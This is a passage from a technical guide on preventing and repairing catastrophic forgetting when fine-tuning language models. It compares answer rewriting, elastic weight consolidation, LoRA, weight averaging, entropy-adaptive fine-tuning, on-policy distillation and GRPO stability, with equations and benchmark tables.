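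They train a separate rewriter, a LoRA adapter on the starting model, with GRPO. It produces ten rewrites of each answer, and each one earns the reward

$$r = r_{\text{task}}\,\big(1 + \lambda_{\text{dist}}\, r_{\text{dist}} + \lambda_{\text{div}}\, r_{\text{div}}\big)$$

The first term, $r_{\text{task}}$, is 1 if the final answer is right and a judge model rates the reasoning as sound, and 0 otherwise. The second, $r_{\text{dist}}$, depends on the average log-probability per token that the starting model assigns to the rewrite given only the question. A rewrite scores 0.73 if this average is one standard deviation above the mean for its group, and 0.27 if it is one standard deviation below. The last term, $r_{\text{div}}$, rewards rewrites that differ in meaning from the others. After training, the rewriter produces one version of each answer for the SFT dataset. If that version fails the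 task check, the original answer is kept.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on medical exam questions with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (scores in percent):

| Training answers | Medical questions | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 50.2 | 45.2 |
| Original answers | 64.8 | 35.6 |
| Restatements from a fixed prompt (SDFT) | 58.5 | 38.4 |
| Rewriter trained on mathematics | 63.9 | 43.2 |
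| Rewriter trained on medicine | 64.0 | 44.7 |

The medical rewriter kept nearly all of the gain and removed about 95 percent of the forgetting. On mathematics with Mistral-7B, ordinary SFT lowered the general score by 19.2 percent of its original value, compared with 7.4 percent for SFT on rewritten answers. Training on the rewritten answers also produced a higher mathematics score than training on the originals.

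Training the rewriter for the Llama model took 38 hours on an A100 GPU, compared with 1.5 hours to rewrite the dataset and 5.8 hours for the SFT itself. A hospital could reuse the rewriter for later datasets, but only with the same starting model. The method also needs answers that a program can check, which exam questions have and discharge summaries usually don't. About 29 percent of the medical rewrites failed the check, so their original answers stayed in the dataset, and these may well be the ones furthest from the model's own style. Nobody has compared the judge's decisions about reasoning with those of human experts, and the largest model tested had 7 billion parameters.

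Training on data similar to the starting model's own output may not be enough to prevent forgetting. Chen and colleagues trained their Self-SFT models on correct answers from the starting model, and the models still forgot heavily. Wang's group used low learning rates, which may account for some of the difference between the two results.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) uses old data only before fine-tuning, to estimate which weights matter most to the old abilities. It then makes those weights harder to change. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced the method by analogy with the mammalian brain, which may protect established knowledge in a similar way. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) gives the loss as

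$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{\text{old},i})^2$$

The penalty grows as each weight $\theta_i$ moves away from its old value, and λ sets its overall strength. The Fisher information $F_i$ measures how sensitive the model's predictions on old data are to that weight. A simple way to estimate it is to compute the gradient of the log-probability of each old answer, square the entry for weight *i*, and average over the examples.

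Take a single weight with an old value of 0, a new loss of ½(θ − 4)² and λ*F* = 3. The total loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 4)^2 + \tfrac{3}{2}\theta^2$$

Its slope is (θ − 4) + 3θ, which is zero at θ = 1, so the weight settles there and the new loss falls from 8 to 4.5. Without the penalty, the weight would settle at 4 and the new loss would fall to 0. In general the weight settles at 4/(1 + λ*F*), so most of the learning happens in the unimportant weights. A weight with λ*F* = 0.1, for example, would move to 3.64 and bring the new loss down to 0.07.

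With λ = 1, the penalty roughly matches the second-order estimate of how much the old loss would rise. In the example, moving the weight to 4 would raise the old loss by 24, and moving it to 1 would raise it by 1.5. The estimate is accurate only near the starting weights, and it ignores interactions between weights.

In *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025) applied EWC to all the weights of a 2-billion-parameter model while training it on Lithuanian web text. They lacked the original data, so they estimated *F* from MMLU, a set of academic questions. Without the penalty, accuracy fell sharply, in many cases even on Lithuanian tests. EWC reduced the drop in accuracy on all seven English benchmarks and improved results on five of the seven Lithuanian ones.

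Šliogeris and colleagues tried λ values from 100 to a trillion, and each run took about four hours on eight H100 GPUs. The model kept its mathematical ability only when λ was above about a million, and above about 100 billion it hardly changed. They compared EWC only with unprotected training, so their results don't show whether replay would have done better. A penalty based on MMLU may also fail to protect abilities that academic questions don't use.

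EWC has to store an importance value and an old value for every weight. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) shows how to avoid calculating *F* separately by reusing the squared gradients that the optimiser already tracks. In tests on images, this worked slightly better than the usual estimate. However, a hospital that downloads only a model's weights wouldn't have those squared gradients. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reduces storage by applying a similar penalty only to LoRA's added weights.

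### LoRA

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights fixed and adds a trainable update to selected weight matrices:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank *r* = 16, *B* is a 4,096 × 16 matrix and *A* is 16 × 4,096, so together they have 131,072 weights, about 0.8 percent of the number in *W*. The constant α scales the update. *B* usually starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. According to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide based on research at Thinking Machines Lab, a well-configured LoRA run can match full fine-tuning with about 67 percent of the compute.

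LoRA trains few weights, but the product *BA* can change every entry of *W*, so having few trainable weights does not by itself prevent forgetting. The evidence that LoRA reduces forgetting is mixed. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) reports that, after instruction tuning on code, models scored 0.509 on tests of old abilities with LoRA and 0.414 with full fine-tuning. After tuning on mathematics, the scores were almost the same, at 0.567 with LoRA at rank 256 and 0.559 with full fine-tuning.

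*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared models that had learned the new task equally well and found less forgetting with LoRA. At high learning rates, though, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. LoRA can also reduce how much a model learns. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), a controlled test on BERT, an older and smaller language model, forgetting over a sequence of tasks averaged 19.9 percent with full fine-tuning and 0.6 percent with LoRA. But the fully fine-tuned models had higher average accuracy at the end, 64.5 percent against 59.5 percent, because they had learned much more along the way.

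Other results show no protection from LoRA. The 15.4-point average loss in Riemer's experiments came from LoRA runs in which the number of trained weights was less than 0.5 percent of the model's total. *Forgetting in Language Models* reports a test on mathematical text in which LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. In some cases LoRA seems to reduce forgetting by more than its weaker learning explains, but a developer can't assume that it will.

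LoRA's rank and starting point also affect forgetting. Narula, Sharma and colleagues, in *Capacity-Gated Forgetting in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on medical exam questions and tested it on 57 subjects. The losses were uniform across subjects below a threshold that depended on the rank, but above it they depended on how close a subject was to medicine. *Least but not Last* (2026) starts LoRA from different principal components of the original weight matrix, which are directions ranked by how much they contribute to it. With enough training, all the starting points reached similar accuracy on the new task, but components in the middle of the ranking led to the least forgetting.

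A clear advantage of LoRA is that a developer can remove the update. If the hospital keeps its medical adapter separate, it can switch the adapter off and recover the starting model exactly. Abu Ayyash (2026), in *Brainstacks*, trained a set of adapters for each of several domains and froze each set after training. Earlier skills survived when only their own adapters were active, as expected with frozen weights, but running all the adapters together damaged the output, so a small additional network was needed to select adapters for each prompt.

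### Averaging old and new weights

A developer can also fine-tune normally and then average the new weights with the old ones:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{old}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

Averaging the two models' weights takes almost no computation and no old data, and the developer can try several values of α without retraining. But a network's output isn't a linear function of its weights, so the average of two good models can be a bad one. Suppose a network multiplies two weights and the result should be 4. The settings (1, 4) and (4, 1) both give 4, but their average, (2.5, 2.5), gives 6.25. If the settings are closer together, such as (2, 2) and (1.6, 2.5), their average gives 4.05.

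This may explain a failure that Harmon and colleagues reported in October 2025. They took three published 7-billion-parameter models and averaged each one's weights with those of the model it came from. For Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenThinker3, even a small share of the original model's weights lowered performance, severely in OpenThinker3's case. OpenThinker improved slightly overall but still showed moderate forgetting. Harmon's group suspects that the weights had moved unusually far during training. They also merged only two models at a time, while earlier successes often involved eight or more.

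Averaging during training limits how far the weights move. The method in *Forget About It* (Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2025) pauses training at regular intervals, moves the weights part of the way back to their old values, and then resumes. Moving the weights 16 percent of the way back four times would halve an initial displacement. The correction works like an EWC penalty in which every weight is equally important, so it needs no estimate of *F*.

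Kleiman and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics and then on law. At the same overall strength, averaging the new weights with the old ones during training retained as much accuracy in mathematics as averaging them once at the end, and accuracy in law was about 2 points higher. Increasing the averaging strength toward the old weights from 0.25 to 0.75 raised accuracy in mathematics from 69.9 to 73.0 percent and lowered accuracy in law from 91.2 to 88.1 percent.

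They also compared averaging during training with replay on four text-classification tasks in sequence, using LoRA. With Qwen3-14B, averaging reached 79.9 percent and replay 78.6, and averaging took 18.5 percent less training time in a timed comparison. Replay methods could do better on smaller models. Averaging needs only one extra copy of the trainable weights. The experiments mostly measured whether a model kept its earlier fine-tuning tasks, so they are weaker evidence of whether it kept its broad abilities from pre-training.

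### Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning

SFT gives the most weight to tokens that the model assigns low probability. A token can have low probability because the model's prediction is spread over many tokens (high entropy) or because it is concentrated on a different token (low entropy). Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, call the second case a "confident conflict" and argue that it causes most of the forgetting. When they left out the tokens that ranked in the lowest 15 percent for both probability and entropy, forgetting almost disappeared.

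Their method, EAFT, keeps every token but multiplies its loss by the model's uncertainty at that point:

$$L_{\text{EAFT}} = -\sum_t \frac{H_t}{\ln 20}\,\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

$H_t$ is the entropy of the 20 most likely tokens. Dividing it by ln 20, its largest possible value, gives a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.98 and two others 0.01 each, and the training answer contains one of the unlikely tokens. The ordinary loss is 4.6, but the weight of 0.04 reduces the EAFT loss to 0.17. If the model instead gives 20 tokens a probability of 0.05 each, the weight is 1 and the loss stays at 3.0. EAFT therefore updates the model almost entirely on the uncertain case, whereas ordinary SFT would update it more on the case where it confidently disagrees with the training answer.

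Diao and colleagues tested EAFT on mathematics, medicine and tool use. In each pair below, the first score is for the new task and the second is the average on general benchmarks:

| Model and domain | Before training | SFT | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, mathematics | 43.8 / 84.8 | 66.5 / 81.6 | 65.5 / 83.7 |
| GLM4-9B, mathematics | 34.5 / 76.6 | 40.1 / 70.6 | 39.4 / 72.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, medicine | 72.6 / 86.1 | 73.6 / 81.3 | 73.7 / 84.5 |
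| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, tool use | 60.5 / 81.1 | 61.4 / 74.8 | 60.8 / 77.5 |

The 32-billion-parameter model is the best test because it had the most to learn. EAFT preserved 21.7 points of the model's 22.7-point gain and removed about two thirds of the forgetting. In medicine and tool use, even SFT gained only about a point, so those results mainly show that EAFT causes less forgetting. The medical model's IFEval score fell from 85.0 to 75.3 with SFT and to 81.7 with EAFT. Calculating entropy adds almost no overhead to training.

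Some confident conflicts contain what the developer wants to teach. When Diao's group dropped the lowest-entropy tokens, a smaller model scored 65.6 in mathematics, compared with 69.3 with EAFT. EAFT reduces the loss of useful training material but doesn't eliminate it. For example, if a drug's recommended dose has changed and the model confidently gives the old one, EAFT gives the correction very little weight. Diao and colleagues warn against using EAFT to correct outdated facts or to train models that are often confidently wrong.

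The results of comparing these methods depend heavily on who runs the comparison. Lin and colleagues found that their own method, TALR, which adjusts the loss of each token by its probability, gave a better balance than LoRA, weight averaging and FLOW, which gives more weight to easy examples. In Diao's experiments, TALR lost more general ability than plain SFT on two of three models, and FLOW did better than TALR on both. A KL penalty, which worked well for Riemer and colleagues, removed more than half of the 32-billion-parameter model's gain in mathematics and didn't reduce its forgetting. Differences in settings probably explain much of this disagreement, so developers have to test a method on their own model and data.

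### What each method needs and gives up

Developers can combine these methods. Riemer and colleagues got their best balance from replay with a KL penalty, and Kleiman and colleagues did better with replay and averaging together than with either alone. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) reports that weight averaging worked better with FLOW than with ordinary SFT.

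| Method | What it needs | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of original data | A sample of the old training data | Extra training steps |
| Replay of substitute or self-generated text | Varied text, and preferably a KL penalty | Extra computing, and some learning if the penalty is strong |
| Answer rewriting | Checkable answers, a judge model and an RL run for each starting model | Several times the computing of SFT alone |
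| Elastic weight consolidation | Data that represents the old abilities, two stored values per weight and a search for λ | Learning that depends on important weights |
| LoRA | A suitable rank and learning rate | Often some learning, without reliable protection |
| Weight averaging | A copy of the old weights | Some of the new skill, or both skills if the weights have moved too far |
| Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning | Only the model's own token probabilities | Corrections to answers the model gives confidently |

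## Training for several domains and recovering lost skills

A hospital may want one model that assigns diagnosis codes, drafts summaries using a fixed template and answers clinicians' questions. It can train the model on all three tasks in one run, train it on one task after another, or train a separate model for each task and then combine them.

### Together, in sequence or apart

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, compared these approaches on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model. Every method began from the same SFT model. On their scale, that model scores 0 in each domain and a specialist trained with RL on that domain alone scores 1:

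| Method | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software engineering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint RL | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Sequential RL | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Specialists, then SFT on their responses | 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Specialists, then an average of their weights | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Specialists, then a scaled sum of their weight changes | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
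| Specialists, then on-policy distillation | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The sequential run trained instruction following first, then mathematics, then software engineering, and its mathematics scores fell during the last stage. Averaging the three specialists did badly partly because it keeps only a third of the change each one made. A scaled sum can keep more of each change, but the developer has to find the right scale.

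On-policy distillation performed best, but its lead over joint RL is small. Most of it comes from software engineering, where distillation solved 252 of 500 tasks and joint RL solved 244, with one attempt at each. Chance could easily produce that difference. Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) also got good results from joint RL in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*. Across four smaller models and two sets of domains, it recovered 92 to 104 percent of the specialists' gains.

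The better argument for separate specialists is that each team can choose its own rewards and settings, and can restart a failed run without disturbing the others. In a joint run, a change to one domain may force the developer to retune everything.

### The order of stages in Nemotron-Cascade 2

NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2, released in March 2026, combines all three approaches. It has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for any one token. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, list the stages that followed SFT:

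1. RL on instructions that a program can check, such as a limit of 200 words
2. Joint RL on science questions, tool use and structured output
3. On-policy distillation from earlier checkpoints
4. RL from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer
5. RL on long documents
6. RL on competitive programming
7. RL on software engineering

Instruction following comes first because training on it can lower the model's scores for answers people prefer, while RLHF had almost no effect on instruction following. A later stage can therefore recover those scores. Yang and colleagues don't present this order as universal, and they used a different one for the previous version of the model. They trained the three skills in the second stage together because the mixture lowered no benchmark score. Responses for all three also took about the same time to generate and check, so the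 GPUs spent little time waiting for the slowest responses.

Some drift remained. RL with checkable answers often shortened the model's reasoning and made its outputs less varied, which could hurt its performance in mathematics. Yang and colleagues also mention that RLHF can partly trade off against instruction following, which is somewhat at odds with their reason for the order.

To remedy this, they used the model's own earlier checkpoints as teachers. They chose the checkpoint with the best validation score in each benchmark category, which gave them three teachers. The chat teacher came from RLHF applied directly to the SFT model, and the teacher for instructions, science questions and tools came from the first two RL stages. The mathematics teacher was the SFT model before any RL, which suggests that the RL stages had weakened the model's mathematics or at least not improved it.

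### A grade for every token

In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response and the teacher for that domain reads it. At each token $y_t$, the teacher's probability and the student's give an advantage:

$$a_t = \ln \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \ln \pi(y_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the prompt plus the response so far. Suppose the student writes "mg" with probability 0.5 where the teacher's probability is 0.8. The advantage is ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, and the update makes that token more likely. If the student then writes a dose with probability 0.6 where the teacher's probability is 0.03, the advantage is −3.0 and the update pushes hard against it. The loss for a response of *T* tokens is

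$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, a_t\, \ln \pi(y_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Training treats $a_t$ and $w_t$ as constants. The weight $w_t$ corrects for small differences between the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model. It is the ratio of the probabilities that the two compute for the token, and is set to zero when that ratio falls outside the range 0.5 to 2. On average, the advantage is the negative of KL(student‖teacher) for the next token, so training reduces that divergence.

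GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a correct step in a failed solution gets the same penalty as the mistake. In on-policy distillation, a teacher model can score each token separately, even when every response to a prompt fails, and one response per prompt is enough. SFT also has a signal on every token, but on-policy distillation combines that signal with on-policy data, which limits forgetting.

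Yang and colleagues' distillation runs typically converged within 40 to 50 updates. On AIME 2025, the model scored 89.9 percent before training on mathematics prompts alone. GRPO raised this to 91.0 after 25 updates, while distillation reached 92.0, the teacher's level, within 30. The test has only 30 problems, so the gap between the methods is less than a third of a problem. The differences were larger on ArenaHard, which tests answers to open-ended requests:

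| Training | Updates | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| RLHF | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| RLHF | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| On-policy distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

The 52 updates don't include the RLHF that produced the chat teacher. The comparison therefore shows how few updates a model needs to learn a skill from a checkpoint that already has it, but gives little indication of how much training the skill takes without such a checkpoint.

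Instruction following barely declined during the later training stages. The model scored 83.1 percent on IFBench, a test of checkable instructions, after the first RL stage, and the finished model scored 82.9 percent. Only a run with the stages in a different order could show how much the order contributed.

### Other models that combine specialists

Several other developers adopted on-policy distillation in 2026. *GLM-5* (2026) describes the same decline in skills over successive RL stages and the same remedy, a last stage that uses the final checkpoints of earlier stages as teachers. More often, developers train specialists separately and distil them into one student, as *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) proposed in January. *Motif 3* (2026) used seven specialists, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) used twelve.

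Some developers add a frozen copy of the student as one more teacher. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), this copy handles prompts from areas that no specialist covers, which make up 5 percent of all prompts in the first round of distillation and 10 percent in the second. The copy provides a training signal only when the student drifts from it, and that signal pulls the student back.

Xie and colleagues dispute that on-policy distillation is worth the extra compute. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each method and trained only on the specialists' successful responses, ordinary SFT recovered about as much of the specialists' gains as distillation did. On Qwen3-8B, distillation took 14.8 times as many GPU-hours as SFT for one set of domains and 23.1 times as many for the other, not counting the compute used to generate the specialists' responses for SFT. Distillation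 caused slightly less forgetting, with other abilities falling by an average of 2.5 points, compared with 3.6 for SFT. In their rerun of one published comparison, tuning the learning rate and removing failed responses raised SFT from 23.8 to 32.1 percent, just below distillation's 32.6. Weak SFT baselines may therefore explain part of the advantage that Ma and colleagues found.

Xie and colleagues trained their specialists with RL alone, which tends to keep them close to the student. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) combined six specialists that had also gone through large-scale SFT and had moved much further from the student. SFT on the specialists' correct responses recovered 11 percent of their average gain, plain on-policy distillation recovered 30 percent, and the paper's full method recovered 97 percent. The full method starts from an average of the student's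 and specialists' weights, trains on questions that a specialist can answer and the student can't, gives every teacher equal weight and includes a frozen copy of the starting point. The specialists were only 3.6 points better than the student on average, so the difference between recovering 30 and 97 percent is 2.4 points.

### Distillation from the starting model

A hospital that has fine-tuned only one model still has a teacher, the model it started from. Thinking Machines Lab, a company that sells a fine-tuning service, tried this in *On-Policy Distillation* in October 2025. It trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, then distilled from the original Qwen3-8B to restore the ability to follow instructions. Yiran's notes on the post give the scores:

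| Training | Questions about the documents (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 85 |
| Documents only | 43 | 45 |
| 70 percent documents | 36 | 79 |
| 70 percent documents, then distillation | 41 | 83 |

Distillation restored four of the six points lost on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, without erasing the new knowledge. Most of the MeditronFO medical models had also lost instruction-following ability, and their starting models were still available.

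Another way is to avoid the loss to begin with. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model as both student and teacher. The teacher sees the question together with an expert's answer to it, while the student sees only the question. The student writes a response, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's. The method needs no reward and no separate specialist. (Its abbreviation, SDFT, is the same as that of the method that restates training answers.)

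This works only if the model can make good use of the expert's answer. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42 percent of the examples unaided and all of them when shown the answers. The teacher also stayed close to the starting model, diverging by 0.68 nats compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on three skills in sequence, it kept each skill while learning the next, whereas a model trained by SFT lost the earlier skills as soon as training moved on. They also tried following SFT with distillation from the starting model, the repair that Thinking Machines used, but this restored only part of what SFT had damaged.

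Self-distillation can help when a dataset has answers but no reasoning. A reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, scored 31.2 percent on medical questions. SFT on bare answers shortened its reasoning and lowered the score to 23.5, while self-distillation raised it to 43.7. But self-distillation took about four times as long as SFT. It also did worse than SFT on a 3-billion-parameter model, which was too weak to learn much from an answer in its prompt. Student models also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text..." when there was no text. Shenfeld and colleagues suppressed this by leaving the first few tokens out of the loss.

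### Bridgewater's financial documents

The investment firm Bridgewater had a problem much like the hospital's, with six related tasks and one model. The tasks included judging whether a news article matters to an investor and finding where the boilerplate in an email begins. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a joint project between Bridgewater and Thinking Machines, reports that five leading models released between February and May 2026 averaged about 50 percent with simple prompts. With prompts written by Bridgewater's experts, GPT-5.5 did best, reaching 78.2 percent.

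The team fine-tuned Qwen3-235B, starting from standard GRPO. The first labels it bought were often wrong, so it trained a model on them and sent experts only the examples where the model and the label disagreed. Bridgewater credits three changes to the training method:

- **Interleaved batches.** Each batch contained one task, and the tasks took turns. This improved accuracy by 12.1 percent over batches that mixed all six.
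- **A clipped loss.** An RL loss called CISPO, with different limits on upward and downward changes, improved accuracy by 10.1 percent over the standard loss.
- **A teacher that improves.** A penalty kept the model near a teacher, which was its own best checkpoint so far. Every 20 updates, the current model became the teacher if its validation accuracy had reached a new high. This added 3.1 percent over using the untrained model as a permanent teacher.

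The finished model scored 84.7 percent, which means 29.8 percent fewer errors than GPT-5.5, and inference cost 13.8 times less per task.

The two companies are reporting on their own work, and the project used Tinker, a training service that Thinking Machines sells. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that the numbers come from an internal evaluation. Bridgewater's own investors supplied the correct answers, and the firm wanted the model to agree with them, but outsiders can't check the result. The published scores cover only the six tasks, so they don't show what the model forgot. The teacher offers limited protection against forgetting, because the team promoted checkpoints for accuracy on those tasks. If a promoted checkpoint had become worse at French, the penalty would have held the model to that lower level.

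### What distillation can't restore

Even with a good teacher, on-policy distillation has trouble with skills that the student almost never shows. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports two rounds of distillation from specialists for the largest model in NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family:

| Benchmark | Before | After | Teacher | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench (command-line tasks) | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
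| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88% |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 87.4 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 32% |
| HLE (very hard academic questions) | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

The reasoning teacher gained its lead on HLE partly from SFT on another model's solutions, which the student had never seen. During distillation, the teacher grades only what the student writes, so a useful line of reasoning that appears once in 10,000 responses will come up about once in ten updates with batches of 1,024 responses. When a brief round of SFT on the teacher's data preceded distillation, the score on office tasks was 46.7, compared with 35.3 without it, but the extra SFT made almost no difference on HLE.

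More SFT can transfer skills the student rarely samples, but it brings back the forgetting. Xie and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student with 8-billion-parameter teachers on tasks that require many steps. SFT recovered 99 percent of the teachers' gains but lowered other abilities by 14.8 points, while on-policy distillation recovered 73 percent and lowered other abilities by 3.3 points. A stronger teacher from outside can even make the student worse. When Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B, the student's score on AIME 2026 fell from 65.3 to 51.6 percent. With a version of the loss that used the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, training collapsed and the score fell to 0.4 percent.

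Distillation cannot teach a skill that no available teacher has. Once the student matches its teacher, every advantage is zero and training stops. A student can still beat one teacher by learning from others, as apparently happened on Terminal Bench. A developer can also add a reward for correct answers to help the student surpass its teachers, as *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes for MiMo-V2.5, but that is new learning and requires a way to score the skill. Nemotron-Cascade 2 trails Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on tests of knowledge, scoring 79.8 percent against 85.3 on MMLU-Pro. Its own earlier checkpoints could not have supplied knowledge that none of them had, and Yang and colleagues point to the need for stronger pre-training.

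Recovering a lost skill therefore depends on which checkpoints the developer has kept. Yang and colleagues could restore the model's mathematical ability because they still had the SFT model and had measured mathematics separately. An automated tuning system that saves only the checkpoint with the best target score may delete the one model that could have been used to teach the skill again.

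## Why reinforcement learning runs collapse, and what stabilises them

Most of the RL runs described so far used GRPO or a close variant, and some failed suddenly. The X-ray models trained with University Hospital Bonn, for example, began to repeat themselves early in training. A run can fail because the model's responses become too alike, because they are out of date by the time the model trains on them, because two programs compute different probabilities for them, or because the reward favours the wrong behaviour. Each fault affects a particular part of the GRPO update.

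### The GRPO update

For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of *G* responses and scores them. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, write the advantage of response *i*, with reward $r_i$, as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G) + \epsilon_A}$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon_A$ prevents division by zero. Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the rarer outcome more weight:

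| Right answers out of eight | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none given | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none given |

Generating responses is slow, so developers usually make several updates from each batch. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. GRPO tracks the change with a probability ratio for every token:

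$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,1}, \ldots, y_{i,t-1})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,1}, \ldots, y_{i,t-1})}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the response. Each token then contributes

$$m_{i,t} = \min\big(A_i\,\rho_{i,t},\; A_i\,\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\big)$$

GRPO averages these contributions over the tokens of each response and then over the group. With $\bar{m}$ for the result, training maximises

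$$\mathbb{E}[\bar{m}] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, a token in a right answer stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20 percent, and a token in a wrong answer stops once its probability has fallen by 20 percent. This keeps the policy from moving far on the evidence of one batch.

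However, clipping does not limit every update. If a token in a wrong answer has become ten times more likely, the two terms in the minimum are −5.8 and −0.7, and the formula takes −5.8, the unclipped term. The update correctly makes the token less likely, but the unclipped term can grow without limit.

### Prompts that teach nothing

When all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero. If the model answers correctly with probability *p*, the chance of such a group is $p^8 + (1-p)^8$. That is less than 1 percent for a question the model gets right half the time, but 66 percent at *p* = 0.05 and 92 percent at *p* = 0.01. As the model improves on easy questions, more groups have all eight answers right, so a growing share of the computation produces no learning from rewards and each update relies on fewer prompts. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, discards these groups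 and samples more prompts until the batch is full.

Discarding them saves computation but doesn't help with the questions the model always fails. *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs* (Noukhovitch, 2026) grouped the 30 AIME 2025 problems by how well Olmo 3 7B did on them before RL. The average score rose during training, but most of the gain came from problems the model could already sometimes solve. Most of the problems it had failed in all 32 initial attempts remained unsolved. Noukhovitch calls this the Matthew effect, after the biblical line about the rich getting richer.

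GRPO often beats simpler methods, and *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) tested whether this is because it ignores uninformative prompts. The paper compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which keeps a model's correct answers and trains on them with SFT. Both methods used the same counting problems and the same automatic checker on Qwen3-4B-Base. GRPO did better by 10.9 points on prompts chosen because the model sometimes solved them, 8.4 points on easy prompts and 9.2 points on a mixture of difficulties. Filtering the prompts in advance lowered the simpler method's score by 2.7 points, so filtering alone can't account for GRPO's lead. The simpler method was tuned over 27 runs, while GRPO used a published recipe unchanged. The experiment covers only one artificial task and one model.

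Small batches also add noise, because a group of eight responses gives only a rough estimate of how well the model usually does. PPO, the older method GRPO is based on, trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate the expected reward at each point in a response. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods across more than 1,200 runs. PPO generally did better with small batches, and GRPO caught up as batches grew. On tasks where an agent uses the command line, PPO led at 128 responses per update and the methods were level by 2,048.

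A critic and a large batch both reduce noise, but a critic also makes systematic errors, which a larger batch doesn't remove. Longer tasks favoured the critic. In a simulated pendulum task with 5 actions per episode, GRPO overtook a critic-reliant version of PPO at a batch size of 4. With 200 actions per episode, GRPO needed a batch size of 65,536 to catch up. A hospital with a few GPUs and a long task may therefore do better with PPO. The command-line comparison used only one run per setting, so the exact crossover is uncertain.

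### Entropy collapse

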